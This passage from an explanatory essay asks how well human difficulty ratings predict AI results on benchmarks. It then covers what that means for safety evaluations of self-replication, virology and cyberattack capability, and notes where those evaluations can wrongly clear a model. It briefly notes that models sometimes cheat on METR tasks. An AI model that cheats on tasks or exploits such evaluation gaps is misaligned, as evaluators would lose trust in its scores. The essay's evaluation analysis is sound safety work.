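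The properties explained almost nothing. Before running the full analysis, the researcher had named three as the most promising. All three had small effects, one of them in the direction opposite to the one expected. In the wider set, only one property had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, and it was barely significant on just one of three measures. That property was whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it had already learned.

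The researcher still thinks models are much better at some kinds of task than others, and gives several reasons why the analysis might have missed it:

- METR's tasks are nearly all software tasks with automatic scoring, so they may differ too little in the properties that matter.
- GPT-5.4's ratings may be inaccurate. The researcher checked only some of them, and several definitions were vague.
- A yes-or-no rating discards information about properties that vary by degree.
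- METR gives a score of zero when a model cheats, even on a task it could have solved honestly.
- The human times are uncertain, and some tasks depend on websites that have changed since people were timed.

Errors in the human times probably account for only part of the remaining variation, and real differences between tasks may account for much of the rest. A curve with a slope of 0.6 implies that the difficulty of tasks with the same recorded length has a standard deviation of about 3.0 in the logarithm of time. The errors in METR's estimates have a standard deviation of 1.05, so they would make up about an eighth of the variance, or about a third if the true slope is nearer 1.

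The null result is also hard to reconcile with the messiness scores, which explained a quarter of the leftover variation in 2025. Both sets of properties include whether an agent can check its work. But the messiness scores came from human raters, combined 16 properties, and were tested on older models. Newer models may have overcome some of the weaknesses that the 2025 list described, which would mean that designers' knowledge of what models find hard becomes outdated as new models replace old ones.

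After reading many records of agents at work, the researcher guesses that models do best on tasks that resemble their training and on tasks where they can measure their progress and improve their work step by step. METR has offered a similar explanation for agents' better results on MirrorCode, another software benchmark, whose tasks come with precise specifications. METR also calls human time "a very imperfect proxy" for how hard a task is for models. Nobody has yet shown that combining human time with a designer's judgment of these other properties gives better forecasts than human time alone for models the designer hasn't seen.

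## What designers expected of their benchmarks and what models then did

Some benchmark designers have said how hard they expected a whole benchmark to be, and other people have forecast models' scores. Most of these predictions are about overall difficulty. Where designers also grouped items by difficulty, the results show whether they ranked the groups correctly.

### MirrorCode

In MirrorCode, which Epoch AI built with METR, an agent must write a copy of an existing program without seeing its source code. The agent gets the documentation and can run the original any number of times. The 25 programs range from small utilities to interpreters for programming languages. An agent solves a task only if its copy gives exactly the right output on every test, and Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests from it.

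Tom Adamczewski, the project's main engineer, liked this design because he could make the tasks harder simply by choosing larger programs. In Epoch AI's May 2026 podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, he said that he had originally imagined a really hard benchmark, but that models could already solve many of the tasks from the project's early phase. This is a recollection rather than a dated forecast, but hindsight usually makes people think they expected what happened, so he probably wasn't exaggerating his surprise.

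Adamczewski also guessed in the podcast that models could copy any program of up to roughly 100,000 lines of code if they were allowed to work for longer, though he called this very uncertain. The best models had not yet copied the largest programs, which were about that size and included Pkl, a configuration language from Apple.

The results came out that summer. According to the paper, as quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 466*, Claude Opus 4.7 copied Pkl, and models had at least one perfect run on 17 of the 25 programs. They never fully solved the other eight, and did worst on ruff, a tool that checks and formats Python code. Adamczewski was right about his own example. He may have been too optimistic about the rest, although longer runs could still prove him right.

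Program size roughly predicted which tasks models would find harder. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that every tested model reliably copied the small programs and that none copied any of the large ones. This seems to contradict Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, which describes successful copies of large programs. The strict pass mark may explain the difference. *MirrorCode* notes that the best copies of gotree, a 16,000-line program for biologists, passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which counts as a failure. Either way, Adamczewski knew which tasks were harder, and his main error was expecting models to start failing at smaller programs than they did.

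Size is still a rough measure of difficulty. One of the targets only selects and reorders the columns of a table, yet Clark lists it at 87,000 lines, compared with 61,000 for Pkl. The estimates of human working time are also rough. Epoch AI believes that an engineer would need between 2 and 17 weeks to do gotree without AI, but nobody has timed an engineer doing it. Claude Opus 4.7 needed 14 hours and $251 for the same task.

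Adamczewski, like METR, attributes the models' success to the precise specifications. Models may also have memorised the original programs, whose code is public. Epoch AI doubts that memorisation explains most of the results, because models reproduced several programs that they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on some that they had apparently memorised.

### FrontierMath

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that none of six leading models could solve more than 2% of the benchmark's problems. It also included comments from two winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Terence Tao predicted that the problems would resist AI for several years at least. He thought that, without a real expert in the area, the only way to solve them in the near term would be for someone like a graduate student to work with an AI model and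 algebra software. Timothy Gowers said the problems he saw were outside his area and that he had no idea how to solve them.

Gowers described how hard he found the problems, but Tao made forecasts about AI, and models improved much faster than he expected. The original problems fall into three tiers, from undergraduate to advanced graduate level. By April 2025, according to Scientific American, the model o4-mini could solve about 20% of them, and Epoch AI's Elliot Glazer moved on to a fourth tier that would challenge even academic mathematicians.

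| Models | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Six leading models, November 2024 | under 2% | not yet written |
| GPT-5 (Tiers 1–3) and GPT-5 Pro (Tier 4), 2025 | 29% | 13% |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | 87% | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | no figure | 98% |

The 2025 figures come from Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) and *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The Claude Fable 5 figures are also Epoch AI's, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI reported the 98% for its own model in *GPT-6 Astra*. Claude Fable 5 was tested on the version that Epoch AI corrected in June 2026, so part of the rise comes from fixes to the benchmark's answers.

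The tiers predicted the order of difficulty in 2025, when models had solved more of the problems in the lower tiers. GPT-5 Pro's score on Tier 4 was less than half of GPT-5's score on the other tiers. The difference has disappeared for Claude Fable 5, although a small real difference could still exist because the corrected Tier 4 has only 41 private problems, each worth 2.4 points. The tiers would have been almost no help in predicting this model's failures, as with the repair times on SWE-bench Verified once models solved nearly everything.

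The problems may have looked harder than they were partly because many depend on specialised knowledge, which models have in more areas than any one mathematician. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that ChatGPT Agent had solved 14 problems that no other model had. It was the only model in the comparison that could search the web, and some of the problems require adapting an obscure result.

The mathematicians were also partly wrong about which problems would be harder for models. Gowers said the FrontierMath problems seemed to be at a different level of difficulty from those of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for high school students. Yet *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that models reached 32% on FrontierMath while they were still very bad at Olympiad problems, which surprised even FrontierMath's creators. FrontierMath checks only a final answer,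 while the Olympiad requires a complete proof.

OpenAI reported a score of 32%, but Epoch AI measured 11% for the same model. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests several possible reasons for such gaps, including more computing time and a different selection of problems. A forecast of a benchmark score therefore needs to specify who will run the test and how, or it could be right by one measurement and wrong by the other.

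Epoch AI also asked mathematicians when AI could automate most mathematical research. Richard Borcherds, another Fields medallist, guessed that AI would overtake people at research in about ten years. Tao didn't expect it to do research unassisted within three or four years. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, by July 2026 AI had made significant contributions to research mathematics on its own, including work on the unit distance problem, an open question about points in a plane. These results came sooner than Tao's answer suggested, but they don't refute it, because he was talking about automating most research.

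### GPQA

GPQA lasted longer than many benchmarks that looked just as hard. Rein and colleagues released it in late 2023, when GPT-4 scored 39%, compared with 25% for guessing. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, said in the podcast that models took about two years to saturate it, meaning that the best models' scores became too high to tell them apart. He contrasted it with mathematics benchmarks that were supposed to be hard but were immediately saturated by o1, one of the first models built for extended reasoning.

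Burnham credits the effort that went into GPQA. Its designers had experts check each question and try questions from other fields, which showed, for example, that physicists found the chemistry questions hard. But this check measures difficulty for people trained in a different subject, and a language model may not have that limitation. How long a benchmark stays hard for models also depends on when it appears. FrontierMath's fourth tier is much harder for people than GPQA, but it lasted a shorter time. Epoch AI began it in 2025, and Claude Fable 5 reached 88% on it in 2026.

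GPQA lasted two years, but that would show that its designers predicted difficulty well only if they had predicted it would last that long. Adamczewski described overestimating what success on the benchmark would mean for other work. If someone had told him in 2020 that AI would answer half of such questions, he would have expected much larger effects on the economy than followed.

### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

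Human difficulty ratings were a better predictor of model results at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates each problem from 5 to 50 for how hard it is for strong contestants. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems.

| Problem | Subject | Chen's rating | Both companies' models |
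|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Not solved |

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Even if the ratings were unrelated to what models find hard, a model that missed only one problem would still miss the top-rated one a sixth of the time. The second company's result adds little, because similar models tend to fail the same items. The gap between 25 and 50 was also unusually wide, so the ratings didn't have to be precise.

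A larger comparison supports the ratings more strongly. Epoch AI put problems from three 2025 competitions on one scale, from the easiest questions of the AIME, an American contest, to the hardest Olympiad problems.

| Difficulty rating | Models' results in 2025 |
|---|---|
| 2–5 | Several models above 95% |
| 6 | GPT-5 highest, at 69% |
| 7 | Each problem solved at least once |
| 8 | Each problem solved at least once |
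| 9 | Neither problem solved |

The comparison has very few problems at the top of the scale. Ratings from the same family did much worse on the DeepMath and Putnam problems. The ratings probably look better in this comparison because the problems cover a wide range and are grouped by level, which hides disagreements about individual problems.

People and models sometimes differed widely on which Olympiad problems were hard. None of the publicly available models tested on the 2025 Olympiad solved problem 1, the easiest for people, although Gemini 2.5 Pro solved problem 3, the second hardest. In problem 1, a person can see that removing one line from the edge of a triangular arrangement leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. Google and OpenAI's models needed paragraphs of algebra to show this, and Epoch AI suspects that the models lack the spatial intuition people use. A year earlier,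 Google's AlphaProof solved an Olympiad problem that Chen rated 40 for difficulty but failed one rated 35.

Epoch AI also made a rare forecast about a single problem. No model did well at first on the March 2025 USAMO, the American olympiad. Epoch AI wrote at the time that models such as o3-mini had much of what they needed to solve one problem, which Chen rated 30 for difficulty, and that small improvements would probably be enough. It based this forecast on models' failed attempts as well as on the problem's difficulty for people. In May, Google announced that Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think had solved the problem.

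### Forecasts of benchmark scores

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks. He published the first results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022).

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
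| Something-Something V2 (actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

When the forecasters began, the best MATH score was 6.9%, and they expected it to nearly double in a year. They also predicted about 52% for 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high at the time. Models almost reached that score three years early.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that asked participants to predict AI progress, including on several benchmarks. When it checked the results in 2025, it found that both subject experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions, had underestimated that progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%. Across the Olympiad and three benchmarks, superforecasters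 had assigned the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts.

Some later forecasts have been closer. In July 2025, bettors in *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath*, a market on the play-money prediction site Manifold, gave 2026 a 41% chance, more than any other year. Claude Fable 5 passed 80% in 2026. Epoch AI had projected 70% for the first half of 2026. It considered this plausible because models had already solved 57% of the problems at least once by October 2025, across all its runs of every model.

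The market for Tier 4 was less accurate. In May 2026, prices in Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* implied a median forecast of about 68% for the year's best score and a 4% chance of a score of 90% or more, the same chance as in February. OpenAI has since reported a score of 98%.

The faulty problems make that forecast look worse than it was. Before the correction, errors in 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems could have limited a perfect model's score to 62%. The 68% forecast was therefore close to the highest possible score on the old version, though the forecasters probably didn't know this.

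### Whether the famous misses are typical

People retell the MATH forecast because it was so far off, and someone who had heard only about it would think forecasters were much worse than they were. Testing whether forecasters usually underestimate models requires forecasts that were chosen before the results were known. Steinhardt's four meet this condition. Models beat three of them, but the MATH forecast was off by 38 points and the others by 10, 2 and 4.

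The tournament also fixed its questions in advance, and its forecasters again underestimated the models. However, both sets of forecasts include MATH and MMLU, and both date from shortly before language models improved rapidly, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to eight. Later forecasts on FrontierMath include one that was too low and others that were about right. Early in 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* said AI would probably soon solve problems no human had solved, and AI did so within months.

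Selection can also hide wrong predictions. Designers who find that models already solve their tasks tend to drop those tasks or make harder ones, and outsiders may never hear about the original tasks. Epoch AI's current MirrorCode leaderboard leaves out the small programs. People also tend to ask for forecasts about benchmarks on which models score badly, where scores have far more room to rise unexpectedly than to fall.

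Underestimates of models' future scores seem to have been more common than overestimates, at least for language and mathematics since 2021. The CIFAR-10 result is a reason not to treat this as a general rule. Designers also shouldn't correct for the underestimates by assuming that every item will soon be easy, since the forecasts were of average scores, not of results on single items.

### Choosing items that current models fail

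Some designers avoid predicting difficulty by testing candidate items on current models and keeping only those the models fail, a method called adversarial filtering. A well-known example is *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question. The models failed about 13,000 questions, which then went to human reviewers.

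Filtering guarantees a low score at first. No model scored above 10% when the exam came out. GPT-4o, one of the models used as a filter, still got about 3%, because models don't give the same answer every time.

When designers remove the questions a model can solve, a low score on the remaining questions reflects this selection as well as their difficulty. Suppose designers collect 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong answer keys. Model A solves 760 (80%) of the 950 sound questions and fails all the faulty ones. The designers remove the 760 it solved and keep the other 240, including the 50 with wrong answer keys.

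| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Sound questions | 950 | 190 |
| Questions with wrong keys | 50 | 50 |
| Share with wrong keys | 5% | 21% |
| Model A's score | 76% | 0% |
| Model B's score | 76% | 40% |

Suppose models A and B are equally strong, but B solves half of the valid questions that A failed and fails an equal number that A solved. On a benchmark that keeps only the questions A failed, B appears far better. If B comes out a few months later, the difference will look like rapid progress, although there was none. Filtering against several models reduces this effect, provided they don't all share the same weaknesses.

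Filtering also quadrupled the share of faulty questions in this example. Something similar may have happened in Humanity's Last Exam. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, estimated in 2025 that published evidence contradicted the answers to about 29% of its chemistry and biology questions. Expert reviewers can remove such errors, but errors are unusually common in the filtered questions they receive.

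Removing the questions that current models can answer doesn't show how far beyond those models the remaining questions are, because the models fail all of them. Designers still have to predict which ones will stay hard as models improve. Their ratings may also predict difficulty less well than they would without filtering, because most of the easy questions are gone and the rest vary less in difficulty.

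In early 2025, the exam's designers wrote that models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of the year. In July, xAI reported 50.7% for a version of Grok 4 that used tools and took only the text questions. In November, Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro without tools. The forecast was about right or somewhat too high, depending on the test conditions. The designers knew the filter had produced the low starting scores, and didn't take them as a sign that the questions would stay hard.

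### Famous conjectures and ordinary office work

By late 2026, models could do some things that almost no person can, but they couldn't meet an employer's standard on fairly ordinary work. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). The same month, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The two leading models averaged 65% of the available marks (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026).

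In an article on how well Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra do real work, Hong (November 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

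Anyone who judged difficulty by how few people can do a task would have ranked the conjecture as far harder than the research article. But the two results are measured differently. A computer can check a proof, and the proof counts as a success even if the model failed on many other problems first. Epoch AI's staff judged each piece of work as they would a colleague's, so a model could earn most of the marks on every task and still pass none. Epoch AI notes that nobody knows what share of important mathematical problems AI can solve, because people hear mostly about the ones it has solved.

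Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks tend to overstate what models can do at work, partly because designers choose tasks that are easy to grade and partly because developers sometimes train models specifically for the benchmarks. Designers also often aim for tasks slightly beyond what the latest models can do, without checking how the results compare with a person's work. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to get AI to do his own job in February 2026, and it failed every task. He forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

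## What misjudged difficulty does to safety evaluations

Epoch AI could test whether models can do its staff's work by giving the models that work. Safety evaluators usually can't do this, because they would have to let a model attack a real company or make a weapon. Instead, experts choose test tasks that they consider necessary steps towards the harm, or easier than those steps. If a model fails these tasks, evaluators conclude that it isn't dangerous yet.

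### What a failed task can rule out

If a model can't do a necessary step, it can't do the whole job alone. This argument doesn't require anyone to rank tasks by difficulty. But if experts only believe that a test task is easier than the harmful work, the conclusion depends on whether the task is also easier for models.

RepliBench, a benchmark from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), relies on both arguments. It tests the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers and keep running there, using simplified versions of steps such as buying computing power. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 RepliBench evaluations, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power and worse at later steps, such as keeping access to the computers.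 An evaluator could still argue in 2025 that models were not capable of real self-replication. That argument assumes that the simplified steps are easier for models than the real ones, and that a model can't get round the steps it fails, for example with a person's help.

Suppose an evaluator uses a single test task that experts consider a little easier than the harmful one.

| Case | Model's chance on the test task | Model's chance on the harmful task | Evaluator's likely conclusion |
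|---|---|---|---|
| Test task is easier for the model, as intended | 5% | 1% | Not dangerous (correct) |
| Test task is harder for the model | 5% | 60% | Not dangerous (wrong) |
| Test task is far easier for the model | 95% | 1% | Possibly dangerous (too early) |

The second case could arise if the test task required reading a diagram precisely and the harmful task didn't. The third could arise if the test required knowledge common in training data, while the harmful task took weeks of skilled manual work.

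The number of attempts matters too. A model that succeeds 10% of the time will probably fail a single attempt, but it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. The 65% figure is the relevant one if an attacker can retry easily and can tell when an attempt has worked.

### Virology questions and laboratory work

The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) covers practical virology, including troubleshooting experiments. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, which were meant to be hard for specialists. They left out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes tests of an AI model called Beam, says the full test has 279 questions, 172 of which require images. Beam answered only the 107 that don't, and the report warns that the results don't apply to the full test.

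The same report covers the related Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which is about pathogens that biosecurity experts selected. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, says that a score of 31% is above the median for expert biologists, even though the biologists answered questions matched to their own specialties. Beam had the highest score of the models tested, but only one percentage point separated the top five.

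These questions are hard for specialists, but specialists in a laboratory can repeat an experiment or ask a colleague. A model that beats them at answering written questions may therefore still be much less capable than they are at laboratory work.

AISI found a similar gap between experts and models in its own tests. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% on its open-ended biology questions and 44% on questions about troubleshooting biology experiments. By late 2025 the best models scored up to about 61% on the first set and about 83% on the second, which is up to 60% and almost 90% higher than the experts' scores.

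Experts' scores would have poorly predicted which of AISI's questions models would master first. On three sets of troubleshooting questions that included images, the experts scored 42%, 48% and 64%, about the same as or better than they did on the written questions. Yet models first beat the experts on the written questions in mid-2024 and on the image questions only in mid-2025. An evaluator who used only the image questions would have believed for another year that models gave worse laboratory advice than experts.

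AI models also learned to design plasmids, rings of DNA used in genetic engineering, later than the experts' scores would suggest. Specialists design plasmids regularly, although it takes them time, but they got most of AISI's written questions wrong. In 2025, models beat the experts on those questions but struggled to design a plasmid from start to finish, for example because they put the pieces in the wrong order.

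AISI has also studied what people can do with a model's help, which is closer to the concern behind safety evaluations. People without a scientific background wrote instructions for a virology experiment, using either a leading model or only the internet. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high with a model (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the model group would have. AISI tested some instructions in a laboratory to check its scoring.

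In other AISI studies, novices with access to a language model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Model use may not explain this difference, because careful people might both consult a model more and do better anyway. AISI has also published few details of these studies. They are still better evidence about laboratory work than any score on written questions, because nobody has to guess how the difficulty of a question relates to the difficulty of an experiment.

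### Solving times in Cybench

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) consists of 40 challenges from professional-level cybersecurity competitions. In each one, the solver has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. The paper measures a challenge's difficulty by its first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took and ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

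First solve times are an objective measure, unlike the points that competition organisers assign before anyone has tried a challenge. But these times show only how quickly the fastest team solved a challenge, and they probably depend on who entered and which challenge the best teams tried first. Zhang and colleagues say that times from different competitions are hard to compare.

In 2024, the time people took to solve a challenge was a very good predictor of whether models could solve it. For 73% of the challenges that had taken people up to 11 minutes, at least one of eight models found the solution. Without hints, no model solved any challenge that had taken people longer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the most, 7 of the 40 challenges.

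That limit came partly from how the researchers ran the test, which gave each model one attempt of at most 15 steps. In December 2024, the US and UK institutes published a test of five models, run with different software. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports that every model reliably solved at least 11 of the 14 challenges with times of up to 32 minutes. The five included GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose limit had been 11 minutes a few months earlier.

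With hints, models solved even harder challenges. When Zhang and colleagues broke the challenges into smaller questions, GPT-4o solved one that had taken people 52 minutes. With three attempts and different software, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one that had taken 2 hours and 3 minutes. A model that can't complete an attack alone may therefore still help someone who can tell it what to look for.

Solving time is a much rougher guide to how hard models will find a single challenge. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model, notes that Cybench's difficulty labels "do not always reflect AI model performance". In the *BRIDGE* study, models' results explained less than half of the variation in solving times. In the US and UK test, models sometimes solved a challenge with a solving time above 32 minutes but failed some shorter ones.

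Some risk estimates nevertheless assume that models solve the challenges strictly in order of difficulty. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a way to convert a model's overall Cybench score into the hardest challenge it can solve. In its example, a model solved 20 of 42 listed challenges, counting five it hadn't attempted as failures. The method assumes that these were the 20 that people solved fastest, which puts the model's limit at about 21 minutes. The estimate would be the same if the 20 left out a few short challenges and included one that took people five hours. The paper calls this use of a single score naive.

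### The UK institute's difficulty tiers

AISI sorts its cybersecurity tasks into tiers by how much experience a person would need to complete them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives these tiers for 70 of its 96 tasks.

| Tier | Experience a person would need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little cybersecurity | 18 |
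| Apprentice | 1–3 years | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | Over 10 years | 8 |

The order of the tiers has broadly held for models. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice tasks. By late 2025 they completed about half, and it was only that year that AISI first tested a model that could complete any expert task. (AISI's trends report describes apprentice tasks as needing less than a year of experience, so the tiers may have changed since.) In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at expert tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. An evaluator who was reassured in early 2025 by models' failure on expert tasks would have lost that reassurance about a year later.

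AISI also assigns each task a human working time, which it measured for over a third of the tasks and took from expert estimates for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* calls these times inexact predictors of how models will do. A newer version of Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that take people eight hours or more, on every attempt. The earlier version had failed about a quarter of its attempts at expert tasks. The longest tasks and the tasks that need the most expertise may therefore not be equally hard for models, though the newer version may simply have been better at both.

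These scores come from timed tasks that AISI deliberately made harder by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without a limit, the models succeeded too often for AISI to estimate a time horizon. The limit makes models easier to compare, but a failure under it is weak evidence that a model can't do the task. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, larger token budgets led to higher success rates. Better software around a model also raised its success rate by nearly 10 percentage points on one set of tasks.

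AISI tests whether a model can carry out a whole cyberattack on simulated networks called cyber ranges. AISI estimates that one range, which has 32 steps, would take an expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It never completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which is meant to test attacks on industrial control systems. But it got stuck in a part of the network with ordinary computers, so the attempts didn't measure its skill at attacking control systems. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

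The ranges could also lead evaluators to raise the alarm too early, because they have no active defenders and don't penalise a model for actions that would set off security alerts. AISI says it therefore can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, and plans to add defences to future ranges.

### Asking experts what a score means

Even a perfect ranking of tasks by difficulty wouldn't show how much harm a model could do. Murray and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts to estimate this directly for the step of a hypothetical attack on a large company where a criminal group develops and deploys malicious software. The experts had to assume that the group had already completed the earlier steps. Forecasters in another study had put the group's chance of success at this step at 25% without AI.

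The researchers chose five Cybench challenges with solving times from 7 minutes to 5.5 hours. For each one, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that challenge were the hardest its AI model could solve. They had 7.5 minutes to read about the challenge and make an estimate, 5 minutes to discuss it in one of two panels, and 2.5 minutes to revise their estimate.

Seven experts took part throughout, and the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood the question. This table averages the revised estimates of the five experts (three in group A and two in group B) who gave figures for every challenge.

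| Solving time of the hardest challenge | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 27.5% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

For the hardest challenge, group A thought the model would add 47 percentage points to the criminals' chance of success, and group B thought it would add 13. The researchers had told the experts what the model could do, so they disagreed about how much that would help criminals. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that solves difficult technical problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that competition challenges are tidy, isolated problems, while real attacks involve many connected ones.

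Estimates within each group were close, with both experts in group B giving 38% and the three in group A giving 70%, 70% and 75%. Discussion probably contributed to the agreement. One expert in group B wrote that it had persuaded them to think more about whether the challenge resembled a real network and less about whether it was hard. As with Angoff panels, agreement after discussion doesn't show that a group is right, and there is no record of real attacks to check either group's estimates against.

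Group A also departed from the order of solving times, giving the two-hour challenge a slightly lower average estimate than the 42-minute one. One member thought the longer challenge was more tedious than creative, and another worried that its solving time was a misleading measure of difficulty. The estimates otherwise rose steadily, but some of the experts said that seeing the challenges in order of solving time had tempted them to raise their estimate with each one.

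Murray and colleagues conclude that more challenges of this kind won't settle the disagreement. They recommend tests that are closer to the harmful work, such as studies that measure how much a model helps people, as AISI's experiment with laboratory instructions did.

### When models pass the tests

By 2026, the best models passed many of the tests that developers had used to rule out danger. Anthropic changed its safety policy that February to put less weight on whether a model crosses a fixed threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the tests of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks from Mythos Preview remained low, but it had to rely partly on judgment because the model had saturated many of the tests.

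Anthropic now assumes that its leading models have some dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, and relies on safeguards. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as able to give significant help with known types of weapon, but not with new ones. The conclusion about new weapons rests on the model's remaining weaknesses. Opus 5.5 performed much like Claude Mythos 5.1 across the tests, and it was no better in several areas where Anthropic had judged the earlier model too weak to give such help.

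The case for safety still rests on the model's failures, even though failures are now the exception. It holds only if experts are right that developing a new weapon depends on what the model does badly. Anthropic says these weaknesses limit the model's ability to replace scarce human expertise, which is less reassuring if the user already has that expertise.

A saturated test can also make a worrying score hard to interpret. Anthropic ran a simulated influence campaign with a version of Mythos 5.1 trained to be helpful but without the usual safety training. The score fell in the range Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation, but the test appeared to be saturated.

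To assess how well models can do AI research, Anthropic looks at real work as well as test tasks. It reported that Opus 5.5 was far from able to replace its scientists and engineers, and that its internal measures didn't show AI causing a sustained doubling of the pace of development. Looking at real work avoids having to rank tasks by difficulty, but it can only detect an acceleration that has already begun.

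OpenAI's policy requires precautions before anyone has shown that a model is dangerous. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached "Critical", a level above its earlier models. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent.

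OpenAI (2026) described GPT-6 Astra at release as its first model to reach the Critical level, and initially limited the model's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities to a group of testers. Anthropic does something similar with its newest models. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, but only Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, is available to everyone. Organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

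With a rule like OpenAI's, overestimating how hard the test tasks are for models leads to unnecessary precautions, which developers can later relax. Underestimating the difficulty is still dangerous, because if a model fails test tasks that are harder for it than the harmful work, evaluators will see no reason for precautions.

### When a cautious margin is enough

However, safety tests arguably don't need an exact ranking of tasks by difficulty. If the test tasks are much easier than the harmful work, a model that fails them is probably safe, even if the experts misjudged every task by a fair amount.

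METR's software tasks give a rough idea of how much easier a test task would have to be than a harmful task. Tasks that take people the same time vary in how hard they are for a model, and this spread is equivalent to a standard deviation of about 1.8 to 3.0 in the logarithm of human time, depending on the slope of the model's success curve. For an evaluator to be 95% sure that the test task is easier for the model, the harmful task would have to take people roughly 70 to 1,000 times as long. Failure on a ten-minute test task would then rule out only harmful tasks that take people at least 12 hours, and possibly only those that take about four working weeks or more. This calculation probably overstates the margin, because it treats all the unexplained variation in success as differences between tasks.

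Using several tests helps less than it may seem, because each test task is compared with the same harmful task. If that task happens to be unusually easy for models, every test will be misleading at once. Suppose each of five test tasks has a 20% chance of being harder for the model than the harmful task. If the experts' errors are equally large for all six tasks, the chance that all five are harder is about 2%, compared with 0.03% if the chances were independent.

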